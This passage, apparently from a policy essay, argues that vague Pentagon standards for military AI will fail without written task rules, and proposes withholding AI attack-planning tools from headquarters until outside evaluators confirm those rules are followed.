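If the compromise fails, the most likely reason is that nobody wrote the lower-level rules. Negotiators in Geneva had concrete measures in front of them and still gave up several to reach agreement. Pentagon officials can repeat "appropriate" from one document to the next without having to negotiate at all. The overdue instruction from the Pentagon's AI office shows that a deadline alone would not prevent this. A stronger remedy would be to bar a headquarters from using AI to draft plans of attack until it has written its task rules and an outside evaluator has watched the staff follow them, which would give the people who want the tool a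 reason to write the rules.
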